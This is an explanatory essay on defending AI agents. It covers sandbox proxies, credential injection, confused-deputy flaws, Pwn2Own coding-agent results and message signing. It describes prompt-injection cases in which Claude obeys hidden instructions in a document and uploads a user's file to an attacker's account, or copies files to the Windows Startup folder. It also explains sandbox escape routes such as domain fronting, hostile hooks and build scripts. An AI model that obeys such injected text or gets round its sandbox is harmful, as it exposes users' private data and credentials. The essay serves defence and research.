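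The proxy has to interpret both the policy and the hostname correctly, and Claude Code's sandbox has had a flaw in how it handled each. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the software didn't properly enforce network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains, so the strictest policy could leave the network open. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a second flaw, which lasted from October 2025 to March 2026. The filter and the operating system used different rules to determine where a hostname ended, so the filter could approve one name while the system connected to another. Aonan Guan, who reported the second flaw, complained that Claude Code's users received no warning about either. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the second flaw before Guan reported it.

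### What the proxy can see in encrypted traffic

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, which Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt by default. The proxy receives the hostname, because the script has to name a destination, and can measure how much data passes. The proxy can't read which page the script requests, what it uploads or which credentials it uses.

The script also chooses the hostname it gives to the proxy. Many websites share servers at large hosting companies, so a script may be able to request a connection to an allowed site and then use that encrypted connection to request a different site from the same server. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could use this technique, called domain fronting, to reach hosts outside the allowlist.

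To see more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate for the site, reads the script's request, then re-encrypts it and sends it to the real server. The script's software accepts the proxy's certificate only if it trusts the authority that issued it, so somebody has to install that authority's certificate in the sandbox. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can then apply rules to the type of request and the path on the server. They argue that agents often need rules this specific because a single allowed address can offer both harmless and harmful functions.

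Decrypting traffic adds the work of managing certificates, as Anthropic mentions. The proxy also handles passwords and private data in readable form, which makes it a more attractive target. Anyone who stole the certificate authority's private key could impersonate websites to the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes limiting this last risk by giving each sandbox its own temporary authority, whose private key stays outside the sandbox.

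### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved address

An allowlist can fail even when the proxy follows it correctly. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that blocks most network addresses but has to allow api.anthropic.com, because the product depends on Anthropic's service. That service also stores customers' files, and an API key, a secret string sent with each request, determines which account receives a file.

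In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a theft that used this feature. A document the user had added contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload one of the user's confidential files to the attacker's account. No step required the user's approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack worked against the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5.

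The proxy had checked the destination and found it on the allowlist. Anthropic concluded that each entry is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter on destinations, which was its earlier view. Allowing a domain lets a script use every function it can reach there, so permission to query Claude had included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account. The same applies to github.com, where an attacker can open an account and receive data.

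Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to the company's service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with the attacker's key fails. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't make the main check on its servers, because a request with the attacker's key looks the same to them as any other request from the attacker's account. But because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an attacker who gained root access there might be able to interfere with it.

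Anthropic knew about the underlying flaw before it released Cowork. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same problem in Claude's chat service. The researcher Johann Rehberger reported it on 25 October 2025 and suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account, which is essentially what the later repair does. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later it said that closing the report had been a process mistake and that such flaws were in scope.

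### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Credentials are safest outside the sandbox, but agents need to use them, for example to download a company's private code. One solution is credential injection, in which a script in the sandbox sends a request without a credential and a component outside the sandbox adds it.

In Cloudflare's GitHub example, a small program outside the sandbox receives each request to github.com and forwards a copy with a secret token added. A company can give each sandbox a different token and replace tokens without changing anything inside the sandbox. The healthcare deployment in *Caging the Agents* adopted a similar design after an audit found credentials in shell start-up files and settings files that every account could read.

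*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether injection hides a credential. The researchers ran a script in a sandbox while a component outside the sandbox held a GitHub token. A request to GitHub succeeded, so the component was adding the token. The researchers then searched the script's environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files and the headers the script had prepared, and didn't find the token. They also sent requests to services that return whatever they receive, and no token came back, so the component wasn't attaching it to every request.

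All 16 of the researchers' security checks passed, but the test was small and the researchers work for the company that makes the product. They didn't test redirects, in which a server sends a request on to another address. In a separate experiment, the component put a key in the wrong part of a request, and the service rejected the request. The error exposed nothing, but the connection didn't work.

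Some programs won't run unless they find a credential. For these, Claude Code can supply a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real value in outgoing requests. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this. If decryption is off, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the real credential isn't exposed. Users should name the hosts that may receive each credential. Otherwise the proxy usually inserts the real value in requests to every allowed domain, and an attacker might be able to read it at one of them.

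Developers can avoid decryption by giving the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. They can also put a less valuable credential in the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends a broker that issues short-lived tokens on demand, with only the rights needed for the current task. A thief could use such a token only for that task and only until it expired.

Claude Code's web version combines a limited credential with injection. Anthropic explains that Git in the sandbox uses the limited credential to log in to a proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the requested change, including whether it goes to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token.

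### Using a credential without seeing it

An attacker who controls the script can use a token without reading it. If the proxy adds a full-access token to every GitHub request, a hostile script can delete the company's code by sending a request that GitHub receives as authenticated. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after credential injection. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with excessive rights. The scores are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but the small drop for excessive rights makes sense because hiding a token doesn't reduce its rights.

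Injection does limit how and when an attacker can use the token. A stolen long-lived key can work from any computer until somebody revokes it, whereas an injected one works only through the proxy. In *Caging the Agents*, the proxy also limits the number, destination and size of requests, which would slow bulk theft. The branch check in Claude Code's web version is more precise because it depends on what the request would change. A read-only token for a single repository is safer still, whatever the proxy allows.

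### Private data, untrusted text and outside communication

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Cowork had all three because it could read the user's files, was given a stranger's document and could reach Anthropic's API. Removing any one would have prevented the theft. Removing untrusted content is the least certain remedy, because hostile instructions can also come through a trusted user, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

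One sandbox can't separate these capabilities if the process inside it needs them all. Sandlock can instead divide a job into stages, each with its own policy, and connect them with pipes, channels that carry one process's output to the next. For the double charge, a company might use three stages:

| Stage | Private data | Untrusted text | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the spreadsheet | This ticket's spreadsheet only | Yes | No |
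| Compare the total with billing records | Yes | No, only the total | No |
| Send a standard reply | No, only the result | No | Yes |

The instructions in the spreadsheet could take over the first stage, but that stage has no billing records to steal and no network access. The kernel enforces these limits regardless of what the model does.

Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock controls what each stage can access but not what it writes to the pipe, so a hostile first stage could pass on instructions instead of a total. They also note that Sandlock can't determine whether the developer has divided the job sensibly. The company can reduce the first problem by making the second stage reject anything except a number. This would block instructions, but the number could still be false.

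*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that measures and limits how much untrusted text can influence its actions. Its planning model never reads the text. A second model, which has no permissions, reads it and answers the planner's questions from fixed sets of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight categories carries three. Ordinary software counts these bits against a limit, β, and counts signals that an attacker can trigger, such as failed requests, against another limit, σ. If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same, an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible steps by varying the text.

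If both limits are zero, the attacker can't change the sequence at all, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly as the limits rise. In tests on tasks that depended on untrusted text, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and 19 bits allow more than 500,000 sequences. The system therefore also needs a policy that forbids harmful actions.

### Tasks that need all three

Staging works for the double charge because the company knows the steps in advance. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a legitimate step often needs all three capabilities. *Trident* gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to handle the requests in a caterer's email. The agent can't plan the work without information from the email, which a stranger wrote. It also needs access to a payment account and a way to reply.

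*Trident* tested 45 tasks, 43 of which left part of the plan to untrusted content. With GPT-4.1, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 68.1% of attempts. Two stricter systems, CaMeL and FIDES, stopped almost every attack, but they completed only 7.4% and 4.4% of the tasks even without an attack. Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack, depending on the model.

Trident achieved this partly by asking the user for approval, about once per attacked run. No attack succeeded when the researchers assumed a user who rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. When they assumed a user who approved everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, and an attack designed for Trident raised this to 10%. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so assuming a perfectly careful user is optimistic. Trident asks less often than an ordinary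 coding agent, and even an approved action must satisfy a fixed policy, such as one that allows payments only to suppliers already on file. On another benchmark with GPT-4.1, Trident cost about 12 cents per run, compared with about 1 cent for the undefended agent.

The support system's orchestrator needs all three capabilities, because it reads tickets, looks up account records and replies to customers. The company could give it only the records of the customer whose ticket it is handling. Hostile instructions in the ticket could then expose only information that the customer is already entitled to see. Restricting replies to that customer wouldn't be enough to prevent a theft, because the customer may be the attacker.

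## When trusted programs act on what a sandboxed agent wrote

The executor's sandbox can hide the billing records and cut off the network, but it leaves one folder writable because the script has to return its results. Programs outside the sandbox read what the script puts there. If one of those programs runs a file from that folder as code, or follows instructions in the file, the attacker's commands take effect outside the sandbox even though the script never left it.

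The policy lets the script write in its folder, so the kernel allows the write. Later the orchestrator, or an employee's shell, opens the file with its own much wider permissions, and the kernel allows that too. Both decisions are correct for the process making the request, but neither check can detect that the second process is now a confused deputy, acting on the script's behalf. Moving the script into a microVM doesn't help if the same outside program still reads the same file.

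### A file copier that the model could call

Semantic Kernel, the Microsoft framework behind the hotel search that ran Python, also has a plugin that runs the model's code in a sandbox on the Azure cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, and code inside it can't access the computer the agent runs on. To move data in and out, the plugin includes helper functions that upload and download files. These functions run on the agent's computer with the agent's permissions.

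In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, according to Microsoft, the download function was mistakenly labeled `[KernelFunction]`, which added it to the list of tools the model receives. The function's `localFilePath` argument set where on the computer to save the file, and nothing checked its value. Because of this flaw (CVE-2026-25592), injected instructions could lead the model to create a program in the sandbox and copy it to any folder the agent could write to, including the Windows Startup folder, whose contents run when the user next signs in.

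The cloud sandbox worked throughout. A helper outside it moved the file across the sandbox boundary, much as Hardy's compiler wrote its output wherever the user told it to.

In version 1.71.0, Microsoft removed the label, so the model can no longer call the function, although a developer's own code still can. Microsoft also added a check that converts the path to its full form, so that steps such as `..` (the parent folder) can't disguise the destination, and compares it with a list of permitted folders. Microsoft says that removing the label breaks the whole attack. The path check is still useful because a developer's code might take the path from the model's output. The check alone would still have let the model put an attacker's file in a permitted folder, where another program might run it.

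INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10 and classes it as path traversal, a failure to keep a path inside its intended folder. That label describes the missing check but not the exposed function. For developers who couldn't upgrade immediately, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) suggested a filter that checks the path in every call against an allowlist. An assessment dated 9 February 2026 in the same record lists no known exploitation.

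The upload function had the reverse flaw in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the agent's computer, so injected instructions could copy an SSH key into the sandbox. A company that keeps credentials out of its sandbox can still lose them through a helper like this one. Microsoft says developers have to turn on the new path checks for uploads.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

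Claude Code supports hooks, which are commands it runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. A project can define hooks in its settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, so anyone who can change the project can add one.

Anthropic gives the example of a developer who downloads a repository to review a proposed change. Claude Code used to read the project's settings at startup, before asking "Do you trust this folder?", so a hostile hook in those settings ran before the developer could answer. The attack didn't involve persuading the model, and sandboxing the model's commands wouldn't have stopped it because Claude Code itself started the hook.

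Rashidi lists two flaws with this timing. CVE-2025-59536, in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111, let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust it. CVE-2026-21852, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, let a hostile repository send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, as the project loaded. Claude Code now does not read a project's settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's machine.

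After this repair, safety depends on the user's answer. A developer who wants to review the code will probably say yes, and the question is about the whole folder rather than the hook inside it. Files can also change after the user agrees. Unless the sandbox protects the settings file, an agent that reads hostile text in one session could write a hook that runs in the next.

Anthropic expects a similar problem with agents' memories. An agent may reload its saved notes, project instructions and the state of unfinished jobs every time it starts, so an instruction injected into any of them is reloaded too. The attack needs no hook, because the model reads the instruction as part of its context. Anthropic thinks classifiers that check this material at start-up will need to become more common.

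### How a file in a project becomes a command

Git, the version-control program, also has hooks, which it keeps in the project's `.git` folder. If an agent could write there, it could add a hook that Git would run the next time the user committed her work. The hook would run from her ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox and with her full access.

Zed therefore blocks writing to `.git`. Its agent can ask the user for extra permissions, such as access to a website, but not this one. That seems sensible, since a request to write inside the user's own project looks harmless and many users would approve it.

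Git is only one of the outside programs that can turn a file into a command. Zed gives several examples, two of them specific to the programming language Rust:

| What the agent writes | What runs it outside the sandbox | When |
|---|---|---|
| A hook in a Git submodule, a project nested inside another | Git | The user commits |
| A build script, `build.rs` | Rust's build tool | The user builds or runs the project |
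| A procedural macro, code that generates other code | The editor's Rust analyser | The editor analyses the project |
| The shell start-up file, if the user has granted access to it | The shell | The user opens a terminal |

The macro is the hardest of these to guard against because the editor builds and runs it without the user starting anything. Zed can't make build scripts and macros read-only, as it does with `.git`, because they are part of the source code the agent is there to write. Its sandbox covers only the agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages. The agent's file-editing tool, the editor's code analysers and any MCP servers work outside it. Zed calls the list of such routes "almost endless" and says that sandboxing alone can't close them all.

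NVIDIA recommends blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are, because hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. It also recommends putting the whole development environment in a sandbox, including hooks and the scripts that start MCP servers. A hostile build script would then be restricted too. However, a developer's editor and build tools need network access and sometimes credentials, and the hostile script could use whatever access the larger sandbox gives them.

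### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin

At the Pwn2Own contests, researchers win prizes for demonstrating flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. The Berlin contest in May 2026 was the first with a category for coding agents. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contests, required each attack to begin with content the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository, that the agent encountered during a common coding task. The attack then had to run the contestant's code and act outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions. The agents ran in their default configurations on Windows 11 or macOS. Prompts that only made a model misbehave didn't count, and neither did attacks that needed an unsafe mode, used a feature as intended or relied on an MCP server that didn't come with the product.

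Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reported the results day by day. Over the three days they add up as follows, where a "known flaw" is one that worked on stage but that the vendor or the organisers had already heard of:

| Target | Attempts | New flaw | Known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

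Ten of the 11 attempts worked, and the contestants earned $205,000. These results don't show how often attacks succeed in general, because contestants may spend weeks preparing and can withdraw before their turn. The count of new flaws in Claude Code was zero, even though all three exploits against it worked. At least one used a flaw that Anthropic knew about but hadn't removed from the version used in the contest.

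The results don't show that anyone broke an operating-system sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so an attack may only have had to get past the permission checks. The contest offered $100,000 for an escape from a Firecracker microVM, compared with $40,000 for Codex or Claude Code. Childs lists no attempt on Firecracker through the final day.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by an employee who took part in some of the disclosures to vendors, traces the flaws in all three coding agents to similar causes: common developer tools have gained powerful features that become liabilities when an agent uses them, and agents ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge. Git hooks and trust prompts fit that description, but the article doesn't identify the flaws, so some may have worked differently.

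The contest may also have missed attacks that need a reboot or a new login to work. For attempts that the contestant launches, the general rules exclude such attacks, and they specifically exclude writing a file to the Windows Startup folder. The rules would exclude the Semantic Kernel attack as Microsoft demonstrated it, even though an attacker outside a contest can wait for the user to sign in.

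In October, the company Ikotas Labs exploited Codex at Pwn2Own Ireland using only one flaw, according to *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026). The company had already exploited Codex in Berlin.

### Rules for output that leaves a sandbox

Developers should first list everything outside the sandbox that reads its output. Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* advises companies to ask what an agent can write, which programs on the host trust those files, and what record remains when a trusted program runs something the agent influenced. In the support system, the orchestrator reads the total and the harness reads whatever the script prints. An employee might also open the results file to settle a dispute, and the spreadsheet program could then run formulas the script put there.

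Making the list takes time, and somebody has to update it whenever the company adds a program. That is manageable for the executor, which does one job, but probably not for a coding agent on a developer's laptop. The company could shorten the list by keeping only the total and deleting every other file the script wrote, but employees would then have fewer files to check when a customer disputed the result.

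Configuration files and hooks should be read-only inside the sandbox. For the executor, this covers Python, its libraries and the harness's settings. Each ticket should get a new, empty results folder, and the orchestrator should never start a job from a used one, in case it loads settings that a script left behind. These limits barely affect the executor, because adding up charges doesn't require changing any configuration. They restrict a coding agent more. Git stores each commit in `.git`, so an agent that can't write there can't commit its own work, and the user has to do it. If its memory files are read-only too, it can't save what it learned for the next session.

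Helper functions that run on the host should stay out of the model's list of tools. When the script finishes, ordinary code can copy one named file from the sandbox to a fixed place, so the model doesn't need to choose the file or the destination. This is less flexible, because if a customer asks for an itemised list as well as a total, the model can't retrieve the list until a developer writes code for it. A tool that lets the model pick from a few file names, but never supply a path, would allow some of these requests at little risk.

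Files and text returned from the sandbox deserve as much suspicion as the spreadsheet that went in, even though they come from the company's own executor. Anthropic warns against this misplaced trust in systems with several agents. A subordinate agent can protect the main agent by reading hostile text and returning only structured facts, but if the main agent trusts those results more because they came from another agent, an attacker has a new way to reach it.

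The harness can enforce this rule by accepting only a number from the executor. But when a script crashes, the model needs the error message to correct its code, and a hostile script can put any text in that message. The harness could replace the message with a code from a short fixed list, such as "file missing" or "column contains text", but the model would then probably need more attempts to fix some bugs. Alternatively, a classifier could scan the message first. Anthropic uses small, fast models to inspect tool results, and accepts that they add delay and don't catch everything. It prefers to scan before the model reads the text because an attack may be undetectable afterwards. If a hostile result causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

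A false total passes all of these checks because it is still a number. A signature would confirm that the total came from the executor, but not that it was correct. Before requesting a refund, the orchestrator's ordinary code should compare the total with the charges in the company's billing records and send any mismatch to an employee. This delays refunds for some honest customers, including those whose complaint is that the billing records are wrong.

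## What a signature on a message proves

After the orchestrator's code checks a total, it sends a refund request to the payments component, which has no other information about the refund. The orchestrator can attach a tag, a short value computed from the message and a secret key. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key, so a tag that passes the payments component's check is evidence that the orchestrator sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way.

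Developers often call any such tag a signature. Cryptographers reserve the word for one of the two common kinds, because the two don't prove the same things. There are four properties to keep apart:

- integrity: nobody has changed the message since the sender computed the tag
- origin: a particular component, or one of a known group, computed the tag
- proof to a third party: an auditor who took no part in the exchange can also establish who computed it
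- confidentiality: only the sender and the recipient can read the message.

Neither kind of tag keeps a message confidential. If a refund request has a valid tag but isn't encrypted, anyone who handles it on the way can read the customer's account number.

### Shared keys and key pairs

Both kinds of tag use a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short value called a digest. SHA-256, for example, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the message gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find another message with the same digest. A digest alone doesn't protect a message in transit, because an attacker who changes the message can compute a new digest and send that too.

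HMAC-SHA256 adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The resulting tag is a message authentication code, or MAC. For a key K and a message m, the sender computes:

```text
HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))
```

H is SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes. Combining K with the constants `ipad` and `opad` by exclusive or (⊕) gives a different key for each of the two hashes. The receiver does the same calculation with its own copy of K and accepts the message only if the result matches the tag. A single SHA-256 hash of the key followed by the message would be unsafe, because an attacker who knew that hash could work out the hash of a longer message with the same beginning, without knowing the key.

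Ed25519 is a digital signature scheme, and its keys come in pairs. The private key gives a secret number a, and the public key is A = aB, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing A from a is easy, but no practical way is known to recover a from A. The signer takes three steps:

1. It derives a number r from the message and a further secret, and computes the point R = rB.
2. It hashes R, A and the message together to get a number h.
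3. It computes S = r + ha, modulo a fixed prime. The signature consists of R and S, 64 bytes in all.

The receiver computes h in the same way and checks that SB = R + hA. A genuine signature passes because SB = rB + haB, which equals R + hA. The receiver uses only the public key, so it can check signatures but can't make them.

This difference matters if the company later disputes a refund. The finance department can produce the request and its HMAC tag, but the orchestrator and the payments component share the key, so either could have created the tag. An Ed25519 signature shows that the request came from the orchestrator, provided that only the orchestrator had the private key.

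The two kinds also need different numbers of keys. For a system of ten components, the options compare like this:

| Arrangement | Keys in the system | Secrets each component holds | What a valid tag shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared MAC key | 1 | 1 | One of the ten made it |
| A MAC key for each pair | 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 | 9 | One of the two holders made it |
| Digital signatures | 10 key pairs | 1 | The owner of the private key made it |

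A single shared key is the riskiest choice for the support system. If a hostile script took over the executor and found the key, it could send refund requests that looked exactly like the orchestrator's. A separate key for each pair of components prevents this because the executor never holds the key that the orchestrator shares with the payments component. Three components need only three secrets, which are easy to manage. An eleventh component in the larger system would need ten new secrets, or one new key pair if the system used signatures. The other ten components would still have to obtain its public key through a channel that an attacker couldn't tamper with.

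Speed is rarely a reason to leave messages untagged. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes AttestMCP, which protects tool calls with HMAC, adding less than 0.1 milliseconds to each call.

### The fields of a refund request

A tag protects only the bytes that go into the calculation. If the orchestrator signed just the amount and the account, an attacker could change everything else. A fuller request might contain:

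```json
{"from": "orchestrator",
 "to": "payments",
 "purpose": "issue_refund",
 "task": "ticket-8841",
 "arguments": {"account": "C-1093", "amount_cents": 4000},
 "time": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z",
 "nonce": "b7d1e05c92fa4c368e20d4517ac9f03b"}
```

The nonce is a random value that the orchestrator uses only once. The table below gives an attack for each field that the orchestrator might leave out of the signature. The attacker can read, change and resend messages but doesn't have the key.

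| Unsigned field | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| `from` | Relabel the executor's message as the orchestrator's, if all components share one key |
| `to` | Redirect a request from the company's test system to the live one, if both accept the same key |
| `purpose` | Turn a question about whether a refund is possible into an order to pay it |
| `task` | Record the refund against another ticket, so that the first still looks unpaid |
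| `arguments` | Raise the amount or change the account |
| `time` | Hold the request back for a month, then send it with a current time |
| `nonce` | Send the request again with a new nonce, so that it passes for a new request |

The `purpose` field is easy to forget. A message that asks whether a refund is possible and a message that orders it may have the same account, amount and ticket. If the signature covers only those three fields, a signature from one message is also valid on the other.

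With digital signatures, the payments component uses the `from` field to look up the right public key, so changing the field normally makes the check fail even if the signature doesn't cover it. Signing it anyway has no downside. The simplest rule is to sign the whole message, since a developer who picks fields individually can miss one, or add a new field later and forget to sign it. The last two fields only help if the receiver rejects requests that are too old and nonces it has already accepted.

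### Two texts that mean the same

These two pieces of JSON describe the same refund:

```text
{"ticket": 8841, "amount": 40.0}
{"amount":40,"ticket":8841}
```

A program reads the same two values from either text, but the bytes differ in field order, spacing and how the amount is written. An HMAC or a signature depends on the bytes, so the two texts have unrelated tags. If the orchestrator signs the first text and the payments component rebuilds the second from the values it has read, the check will fail even though nobody has tampered with the message.

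This happens easily when the components use different programming languages. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for signing MCP messages, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript's standard function writes as `1` and Python's as `1.0`. Both sides therefore need a canonical form, a single agreed way to write each message. *MCPS* uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), a published standard that sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them, chooses the shortest way to write special characters and writes 1.0 as `1`. The first refund above then becomes identical to the second.

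The standard doesn't specify which fields a message should contain. If one program leaves out an empty field and another writes it as `""`, the canonical forms of their messages still differ. The A2A protocol requires signers to drop most fields that hold their default values, so software that leaves those fields in will reject valid signatures.

Canonical forms can also create a security problem if two programs parse the same message differently. An attacker could add a second `amount` field to a signed request. If the code that checks the signature keeps only the genuine amount, but the refund code keeps the attacker's, the check passes and the refund code pays the wrong amount. The payments component should reject messages with repeated fields and pay from the same values it checked.

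The receiver can avoid most of this by checking the signature against the bytes exactly as they arrived, before reading them as JSON. The sender signs the text it sends, so the receiver doesn't have to rebuild that text. This works as long as no program on the way rewrites the message, for example by reformatting it or by storing it in a database and writing it out again.

### Brokers that can alter a message

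Many companies rely on TLS to protect messages between components. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, so each can confirm which service it is connected to. Nobody between them can read the traffic or change it undetected. If the orchestrator connects directly to the payments component, mutual TLS provides integrity, origin and confidentiality, and a small system may need nothing more. However, mutual TLS doesn't provide proof for an auditor, because it protects the connection and leaves no signature on the stored message.

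Agents often communicate through a broker or gateway, which may belong to another company. The orchestrator has one encrypted connection to the broker, and the broker has another to the payments component. Both connections can be set up correctly, with valid certificates, but the broker still decrypts each request before passing it on. An attacker who controls the broker can change a refund of $40 to one of $4,000, and the payments component will receive it over a connection that passes every TLS check. If the orchestrator signed the request, the payments component could detect the change by checking the signature, because the broker doesn't have the orchestrator's signing key.

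Researchers call this an agent-in-the-middle attack. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when nothing detects it. In their tests, an orchestrator model read a request and listed the request's requirements, which other agents had to follow. A relay between the agents weakened, changed or deleted one of the requirements. With Qwen3-8B, the final decision broke that requirement 79.2% of the time when the list was unsigned and never when it was signed.

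The zero was expected, because the software was bound to detect any change to the signed text, and Chen and colleagues treat it only as a check that their system worked. The other half of the result is more useful because it shows that the agents usually didn't notice an altered requirement without help. The tests used HMAC. The researchers later repeated the checks on the recorded lists with Ed25519 and got the same result every time. In both cases ordinary code held the key, and no model received it.

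Signing also causes a problem here when a relay changes a message for a good reason, such as shortening it for a model with limited context. The shortened message no longer matches its signature, so the receiver has to reject it. That may be better than losing a requirement without noticing, but the work stops until somebody sends the full text.

### Voting instead of keys

In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) try to stop agent-in-the-middle attacks without keys. They argue that issuing, storing and regularly replacing a private key for every agent is a burden when the agents belong to different organisations, and that agent systems are prone to leaking what they hold.

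MIRROR sends each message over several routes, such as different gateways or network providers. With five routes, three carry the full message and its SHA-256 digest, and two carry only the digest. The receiver accepts the message if more than half of the routes deliver the same digest. An attacker who controls two routes can change the message there and compute a matching digest, but the other three routes still form a majority with the original digest.

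The researchers tested this on AutoGen, with an attacker that inserted a malicious function into code as it passed between agents. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every task in two sets of programming problems. With MIRROR, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two of the five routes, and always succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more.

Lun and colleagues point out that this result follows from their assumptions. If most routes are honest, the honest digest must win the vote, so the experiment shows only that the software works as designed. The 100% figure for the undefended system is evidence that the agents accepted altered code, but the researchers had to rebuild the attack from a published description and advise against relying on its exact success rate. Another framework, CAMEL, was much less vulnerable, with average attack success rates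 of 27.5% and 37% on the same two sets.

The difficult assumption is that an attacker who controls one route doesn't control the others. The experiment couldn't test this because all five routes shared one backend. In a real deployment, five routes through a single provider would give no protection from that provider. Five routes split two, two and one across three providers would survive the loss of any one provider, unless two of the providers secretly rented the same equipment.

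MIRROR compares well with asking another language model to judge each message. In a test with the MetaGPT framework, the judge used 35 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the undefended system, while MIRROR used no extra tokens. The judge also blocked up to 44.2% of harmless output in the CAMEL tests, but none in the AutoGen tests. The researchers didn't compare MIRROR with signatures.

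For the support system, signatures look like the better choice. The same company runs the orchestrator and the payments component, so it can easily give each a key, and the key can stay in ordinary code where the model can't leak it. One broker also takes fewer resources than five independent routes. Voting doesn't identify the sender, because the digest involves no secret. The one clear advantage of voting is that MIRROR still delivers a message if a minority of its routes drop it, whereas a broker can throw away a signed request.

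### Jupyter's messages to code kernels

Jupyter, open-source software for running code in notebooks, signs requests to run code. The program that runs the code is called a kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. An executor could use a Jupyter kernel to run the scripts that the orchestrator's model writes.

Each message has four main parts: a header, the header of the message it answers, metadata and the content, which includes any code to run. The sender turns each part into bytes and computes HMAC-SHA256 over all four in order. It sends those same bytes, so the receiver can check the signature before parsing them and doesn't need a canonical form. The signature covers the message identifier, type, date and username in the header.

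The signature doesn't cover the routing information at the front of the message or any binary data attached at the end. None of Jupyter's official message types use binary attachments, but some extensions do, including the interactive controls in notebooks and IPython Parallel, which spreads work over several machines. Someone who could alter traffic to such an extension could change the attached data without invalidating the signature.

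Several users can connect to one kernel, and they normally share the key from a single connection file. Anyone with that key can make a valid tag for a message that has another user's name in the header. An empty key turns off the checks, so an executor on a shared network should refuse to start a code kernel without a key, just as it should refuse to run without its sandbox.

### Signed user messages in aiAuthZ

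A person starts a refund request in the support system, but the orchestrator's signature doesn't show who that person was. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway designed to connect each tool call to a user. When a user sends a message to an agent, software computes an HMAC with that user's key. The HMAC covers the user's identifier, the session, a SHA-256 digest of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway checks the HMAC and makes that user the session's active user.

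Each of the agent's later tool calls repeats the identifier of the last verified message instead of carrying the user's signature, and the gateway looks up who sent that message. It then applies a policy that sets which tools that user may call and with which arguments. The policy is stored where the agent can't change it. If a web page contains the words "the owner has approved this", the gateway ignores them, because only a valid tag can change the active user.

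Kodathala ran eight attacks, based on real incidents, on 15 models. The models that completed the tests refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, none of the attacks succeeded against any model. In a separate comparison on nine incidents, aiAuthZ blocked all nine, while a policy that checked arguments but not identity blocked four. Kodathala built both, so the comparison isn't independent, but it suggests that checking the user's identity helps beyond checking arguments alone.

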